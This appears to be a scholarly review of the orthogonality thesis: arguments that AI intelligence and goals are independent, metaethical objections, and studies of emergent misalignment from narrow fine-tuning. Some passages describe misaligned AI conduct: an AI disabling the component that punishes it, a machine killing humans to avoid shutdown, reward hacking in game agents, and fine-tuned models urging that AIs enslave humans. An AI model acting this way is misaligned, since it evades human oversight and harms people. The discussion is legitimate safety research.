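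To get to machines that could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines asking an impossibly powerful agent to design one. If the agent wanted paperclips, it would design the best paperclip maker it could. This doesn't settle the matter, because the best possible paperclip maker might still not be very intelligent. Armstrong answers that anyone who denies the thesis has to accept that, for some goal G:

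- No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not produce one.
- A highly motivated human society with huge resources could not produce one in a million years.
- A human or alien society that badly wanted to achieve G, and had the resources, could not do so.
- No reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

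Armstrong says that the later claims follow from the first, so they aren't separate evidence against it, though they make it harder to believe. The claim that a society couldn't achieve G seems especially implausible, because people can organise themselves to do almost anything if someone pays or threatens them enough. But people who worked for pay or under threat would want G only as a means. Like Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips, the example of such a society shows that intelligence can serve G, but not that something equally capable could have G as its final goal.

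### Machines as capable as people

Armstrong suggests several ways to give a human-level AI an unusual goal. Some designs have a separate utility function, which a programmer could replace. Programmers might also copy human minds, whose goals range from the saint's to the serial killer's. Or they could build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's plans.

Armstrong's most inventive proposal is to build a threat into the AI. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. A programmer could similarly build an AI from two parts. A simple part would measure progress towards a goal G and punish the other part if progress was poor. The other part would be an intelligent agent whose overriding goal was to survive.

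By Armstrong's informal test, the whole system has goal G if it reliably brings G about. But the intelligent part could also survive by disabling the simple part, and it would be more likely to succeed as it became more capable. The design is therefore more convincing for human-level machines than for superhuman ones.

### Superhuman machines

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable to the objection that whatever process produces superhuman machines might reach only some goals. He distinguishes the claim that large categories of goals are out of reach from the stronger claim that all such machines would converge on a few. He considers convergence very unlikely because it would have to happen even though designers who wanted a different goal would do everything they could to prevent it.

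Armstrong's best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI that wanted paperclips. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each option would lead to and choose the one that made the most paperclips, so the combined system would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Critics who reply that an Oracle that intelligent would refuse to help, or would lie, have to say that nobody can build a superintelligent machine that simply answers questions, which is a lot to claim without evidence. Armstrong adds that they must also believe that a superintelligent machine could always trick its overseers, however careful they were.

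Armstrong grants that none of this proves the thesis for machines that people could build. For those he defends what he calls a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that his paper is as ambiguous as Bostrom's. "Extremely little constraint" could mean that few goals are impossible for a highly intelligent agent, or that an agent's intelligence is hardly any evidence of what its goals are. Armstrong's designs support only the first reading.

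### What Armstrong's draft left open

The draft also contained a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, about what people had reason to believe before anyone had built such machines. Armstrong wrote that, as far as anyone knew, people who could build superintelligent AIs could give them more or less any goal. He expected this version to narrow as people learned more, and to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, when people could tell which goals were likely. He left it out of the published paper. Developers now train very capable systems, so by Armstrong's reasoning, evidence about that training should replace this version of the thesis.

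Another commenter on the draft suggested that a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that the same ability might lead every such machine to the same goal. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show this was very unlikely, not impossible. He asked why anyone would find the idea plausible, and whether they would if it were about mathematical ability instead. The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both "ought" questions, and that among the minds we know about, those that can improve their decision methods through philosophy also tend to choose their goals that way. The commenter added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so they might all come to reject arbitrary goals.

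Someone else asked how giving up an arbitrary goal would help an agent achieve it. This is a good reply if the agent already has a definite goal and bases every choice on it, but humans may not have such goals, and a machine that resembled us might not either. Since humans are the only examples, the correlation is weak evidence that philosophical ability determines a mind's goals. But Armstrong doesn't show that such a link is very unlikely, and if it existed, it would explain why many of his designs would fail.

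### Does the definition replace Hume's premise?

Hume argued that reason alone can't supply a motive. Bostrom and Armstrong define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, so they may seem to have assumed what Hume tried to prove. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly criticizes classical decision theory for assuming that what an agent knows is separate from what it values, by representing them as independent variables.

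But the definition settles only how we describe a machine. Suppose we define "athletic" as fast and strong. Then being cruel doesn't make someone less athletic, but there still might not be any cruel athletes, because athletic training might make everyone kind. Similarly, the definition rebuts the claim that a machine with a strange final goal would be irrational, but not the claim that becoming good at planning would always cause a machine to care about people. To rebut that, the thesis needs either Armstrong's designs or Bostrom's alternatives to Hume.

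### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this narrow definition undermines the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both, but think that "intelligence" means different things in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. To escape our control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal without questioning it.

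Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about extinction suppose that the machine could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. But even if people can revise their goals, it doesn't follow that every highly intelligent machine would.

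They also consider adding the premise that a machine might see that its goal was wrong and have no motive to change it, "for Humean or other reasons". They think the premise would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But a highly intelligent machine that knew its goal was wrong and kept it would be an example of orthogonality.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal, but it would need some standard for deciding whether to change it, and that standard would be its current goal. A machine whose goal was to produce paperclips would evaluate a switch to preserving ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips, which it usually would not.

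Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese. He thinks the Go machine would similarly reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, because to that machine "negative utility" means winning fewer games. He doesn't need this step, because the machine could accept that killing everyone is terrible and still choose whatever wins the most games, as in Yudkowsky's facts-only picture.

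Häggström allows that a machine would sometimes change its goal. A more powerful AI might order a paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refused, the other AI would destroy it, along with any paperclips it came across. If it agreed, the other AI would maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips. The maximiser would agree because that would result in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) presents counterexamples that depend on the machine's environment. These count against a strong version of the thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in any environment, but not against the weaker version that each combination is possible in some environment, which is all the existence claim requires.

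The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise, by some more fundamental standard, that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind. That might be impossible if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and act on.

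## The case that moral knowledge or learning could shape an AI's goals

A machine that discovered a moral truth would change its final goal for that reason alone only if a belief could move it without help from a desire it already had. Whether any belief can do this is part of what the philosopher Michael Smith called "the moral problem". Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, sets the problem out as three claims that each look plausible:

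- Moral judgments express beliefs about moral facts (cognitivism).
- Moral judgments motivate the people who make them (motivational internalism).
- Motivation requires a desire, which is a different kind of attitude from a belief (the Humean theory of motivation).

If moral judgments are beliefs and motivate by themselves, then some beliefs motivate by themselves, which the Humean theory rules out. Some philosophers, including Smith, try to reconcile the three claims, and others reject one.

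### Giving up one of the claims

Noncognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. They think judging killing to be wrong is more like wanting people not to kill. If they are right, a superintelligent machine could know every fact about killing, including how strongly people disapprove of it, without judging it wrong, because gaining beliefs would not necessarily give it that attitude.

Externalists deny that moral judgments motivate by themselves. On their view, a machine might correctly believe that killing is wrong, but this belief would motivate it only if it also had some relevant desire, such as a desire to do what is right. A machine built to want paperclips might not have that desire.

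Other philosophers reject the Humean theory. As Finlay explains, some of them think that beliefs can sometimes motivate on their own, and others think that moral judgments share features of both beliefs and desires. Only on these views could a moral belief motivate an AI without a separate desire. But to refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that moral beliefs motivate every highly intelligent mind, not just some, and do so strongly enough to outweigh whatever else it wants.

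### The view that desires answer to reason

According to the 2015 Oxford University Press essay *What might superintelligences value?*, Humeans think that learning about the world may show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so more knowledge should change what rational beings want until their desires converge. A reader objected in the comments that Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, it might rule out some ways of making paperclips without ruling out the goal itself.

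A critic who believes in moral truths can start from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad pain is, and he would start to care. The critic can argue that a far more intelligent mind should similarly see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Such a mind would need to be good at mathematics and logic, where observation alone can't provide the answers, so it would be strange if its reasoning failed only on questions of value. We can imagine a genius who understands everything except evolution, but we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to have such an isolated gap.

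This is a fair warning against treating the paperclip maximiser as likely just because we can imagine it, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that one could exist. A mind that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about bacteria, but it isn't clear what a machine would get wrong because it wanted paperclips. Mistaken moral views also needn't contradict one another, so a mind that started with strange ones might reason its way to views that were consistent but still mistaken.

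### Häggström's three conditions

According to Häggström, a superintelligence would give up making paperclips on moral grounds only if three conditions held: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He calls the second condition "moral cognitivism", though the term usually means only that moral judgments are beliefs. The third condition is also stronger than ordinary internalism.

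Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he accepts that if they did, most of his argument for stable paperclip goals would fail. He also describes an intermediate possibility that Armstrong pointed out to him. A machine that keeps revising its final goal might have only a limited number of stable goals to settle on, so designers would need to start it close to a good one. According to the orthogonality thesis, by contrast, it could settle on almost any goal, and if Häggström's conditions hold, it would always settle on the one that morality prescribes.

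Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe. Häggström considers what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that agents should maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including our bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. The Oxford University Press essay describes a similar risk, that machines designed to be friendly might realise that humans don't matter. So someone who thinks that all intelligent minds converge on the moral truth still has to show that this truth is good for us.

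Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers to show that the premises of this argument are fairly popular. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly split over internalism, with 41% for it and 45% for externalism. If these answers were independent, about 27% would accept both realism and internalism, but Dung warns that realists seem more likely to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. The survey had no question about whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says that scepticism about this has only a minor role in current debates.

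### What internalism implies about a machine

Many internalists think that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh moral ones. A paperclip maximiser might not meet those conditions. Dung nonetheless grants the critic a strong form of internalism without these conditions, and argues that even this doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser.

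Dung's argument relies on the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good ethical advice but has no inclination to act morally. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because by "wrong" the professor only means "what other people call wrong". They can say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung calls this "not comforting", since internalism implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, not that it wouldn't kill.

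A critic can still say that a mind without genuine moral judgments lacks some knowledge, and that a superintelligence would not lack any. On his LessWrong page, Yudkowsky discusses a similar view he calls "universalist moral internalism", which says that whatever is right must, by definition, motivate every being that understands it. He accepts that the orthogonality thesis contradicts this view, but thinks most modern internalists hold the weaker view that people who call an act right are saying, among other things, that it motivates them.

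Yudkowsky lists several ways to defend the universalist view. Its defenders could refuse to call the paperclip maximiser intelligent, even if it could build structures around stars to collect their energy. They could say that it doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it could predict everything that people would say and think about it. Neither answer changes what the machine can do. They could also claim that such a machine would have to be worse than other minds at some practical task. This would be a real objection to the thesis, but they would need evidence about how minds work, which a definition of "right" can't provide.

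### Would an agent change its own final goal?

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, as people sometimes do. Defenders reply, as Häggström did to Müller and Cannon, that an agent judges any change of goals by its current goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders and he doesn't want people to be murdered.

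Yet humans do seem to change their final goals, and Dung offers two replies. The first is that our true final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems doubtful, since people go on hunger strike for causes they believe in. His better reply is that humans and AIs may differ, because training may fix an AI's final goals by a process independent of its reasoning, whereas human goals may depend partly on human reasoning.

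Goal stability has known exceptions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* cites Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an agent might change its goals if it cared about what form they took, if storing them used a lot of resources, or if changing them would improve its dealings with others. The paper concentrates on the last case and gives the example of an AI that wants help from someone called Alice.

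Suppose an AI that cares only about paperclips would gain 100 of them with Alice's help, and the reward it promises her would use up 30. Once she has helped, the AI does better by keeping the reward, so Alice doesn't trust the promise and doesn't help, and the AI gains nothing. If it visibly changed its goals so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would help and the AI would gain 70 paperclips. It would therefore choose to care about keeping its word as well as about paperclips.

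This works only if the AI expects to achieve its old goals better by changing them, cares how others treat it, and can show them at least part of its new goals. The paper suggests that under extremely competitive conditions, AIs might give up almost all of their original goals and converge on similar ones that help them influence each other. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change. These exceptions depend on what an agent can gain from others, so they don't support the idea that moral knowledge changes goals.

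The argument from goal stability also applies only to changes an agent chooses to make to its goals. Training can change a system's goals whether or not the change serves its existing ones.

### Learning facts and values together

Dung thinks that to undermine the thesis, critics need to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without having particular goals. Peter Railton may be making such an argument.

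In a 2020 work that Dung quotes, Railton uses evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to respond to what is relevant to finding the truth may depend on each other. If so, moral responsiveness in a highly intelligent AI might be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning, so a machine could give the best answers to moral questions without caring about them.

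This is a good reply if "responding" to someone's pain means recognising that it matters. But it could also mean being moved to help, and then Railton would be claiming the kind of link that Dung says critics need to show. However, the evidence about psychopaths concerns human brains, and Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that any intelligence might need values because an agent can't consider every consequence of every action. Chess has about 30 moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences. The real world has far more possibilities. Living things cope because their values direct their attention to what is relevant, so that an animal notices a predator and ignores most of the background. According to the paper, language models get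 a similar sense of relevance from human writing and absorb human values along with it. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, and that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would have zero probability of suggesting human flesh as a raw material.

The problem of relevance is real, but chess is an awkward example of it. Chess programs beat the best human players without searching every sequence, and the only thing they need to value is a strong position. A paperclip maximiser would need a good sense of what was relevant to paperclips, which is different from caring about people. The paper's better argument is that a system trained on human writing will tend to pick up human values, though how likely this is depends on what developers do to the system afterwards.

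### Selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it argues that we shouldn't expect such a simple goal to last while a machine improves itself and competes with others. "Paperclip" is a rough human concept, and a machine whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep working out what counted as one. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have to do this extra work, so the essay expects machines that want to become more intelligent to win.

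A paperclip maximiser could also pursue intelligence as a means to more paperclips. The essay grants this but argues that this would probably survive long competition less well than valuing intelligence directly. A harder problem is that one machine might defeat all its rivals early, before selection had much effect. The essay calls this the crux and answers that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence. That seems right, but it shows only that the machine would have to stay intelligent, not that it would stop pursuing paperclips.

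Much of the essay's evidence comes from people, whose urge to explore the next valley eventually led them to map the early universe. But by the essay's own account, people still care about dinner and flirting. It also lists results that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping to their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changed. If the essay is right, the machines that prevail will treat us no more kindly than the paperclip maximiser would.

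### One training method, many rewards

Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a higher score. The developers choose the scoring rule, called the reward function. Dung argues that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function. Some systems trained on video games have become skilled at collecting points by going round in circles instead of playing as intended, even though the behaviour served no other purpose.

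But some goals are harder to train than others. If the only reward is for finishing a very long game, a system may never finish it by chance and so may never learn anything. Developers can add rewards for exploring or collecting resources, but the system may then adopt those as goals too. None of this suggests that the goals that are easier to train are moral. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and whether his point extends to systems trained in other ways. A trained system may also not end up with exactly the goals its developers rewarded.

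### Models trained on insecure code

In February 2025, researchers released experiments in which training a language model on one narrow task changed its behaviour far more widely, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarises those experiments and adds new ones. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant responded to a request for coding help by writing code with a security flaw, and didn't mention the flaw.

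After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave people dangerous advice. On selected questions unrelated to coding, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

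The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as for teaching. Neither produced similar misalignment. They suspect that the intentions implied by the examples, not just the code, changed the model's wider behaviour. OpenAI found a similar effect when it trained a model to give wrong answers in any of many narrow subjects, but not when it trained the model to give correct ones.

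Critics of the thesis can take this as evidence that a model's values aren't a separate part that developers can change one piece at a time, since teaching the model to deceive programmers also changed what it told people about their marriages. Defenders can point out that the secure-code and insecure-code models both started from GPT-4o, and that whatever GPT-4o had learned from human writing didn't keep the insecure-code model decent. The model trained on requested insecure code supports their case especially well, because it learned from the same flawed code without becoming broadly misaligned. This suggests that the link is between one kind of bad behaviour and another, rather than between a skill and a set of values. None of the models shows what a final goal would be like in a superintelligence, and Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as not directed at any goal.

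Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, help explain why the change spreads. They found that a model can learn to behave badly only on the narrow task, but that this takes an extra penalty during training. General misalignment is a more stable and efficient way to fit the same examples. Narrow misalignment is therefore possible but less likely than general misalignment, which fits the existence claim but counts against the idea that all mixtures of traits are equally easy to produce.

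Developers may be able to change which traits go together in a model. *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* describes a way to create and remove links between traits, and reports using it to give a misaligned model a love of owls and to make other models less likely to become broadly misaligned. Preferences can also spread between models without any argument for them. Zershaaneh Qureshi gives an example when introducing an interview with Owain Evans, who supervised Betley and colleagues' project. A model that preferred owls generated apparently meaningless sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Training changed the second model's preferences without teaching it anything about owls that would justify the change.

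If bad traits go together, good ones might too, and developers could then improve a model's behaviour in many areas by training it in one. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page of the supplement to their book. They think it is a good sign for relatively weak AIs but doubt that it matters much for superintelligence, because whatever a model has learned to treat as "goodness" probably only overlaps with actual goodness. A superintelligence that pursued its learned version as hard as possible could produce outcomes that fit that version but are not good.
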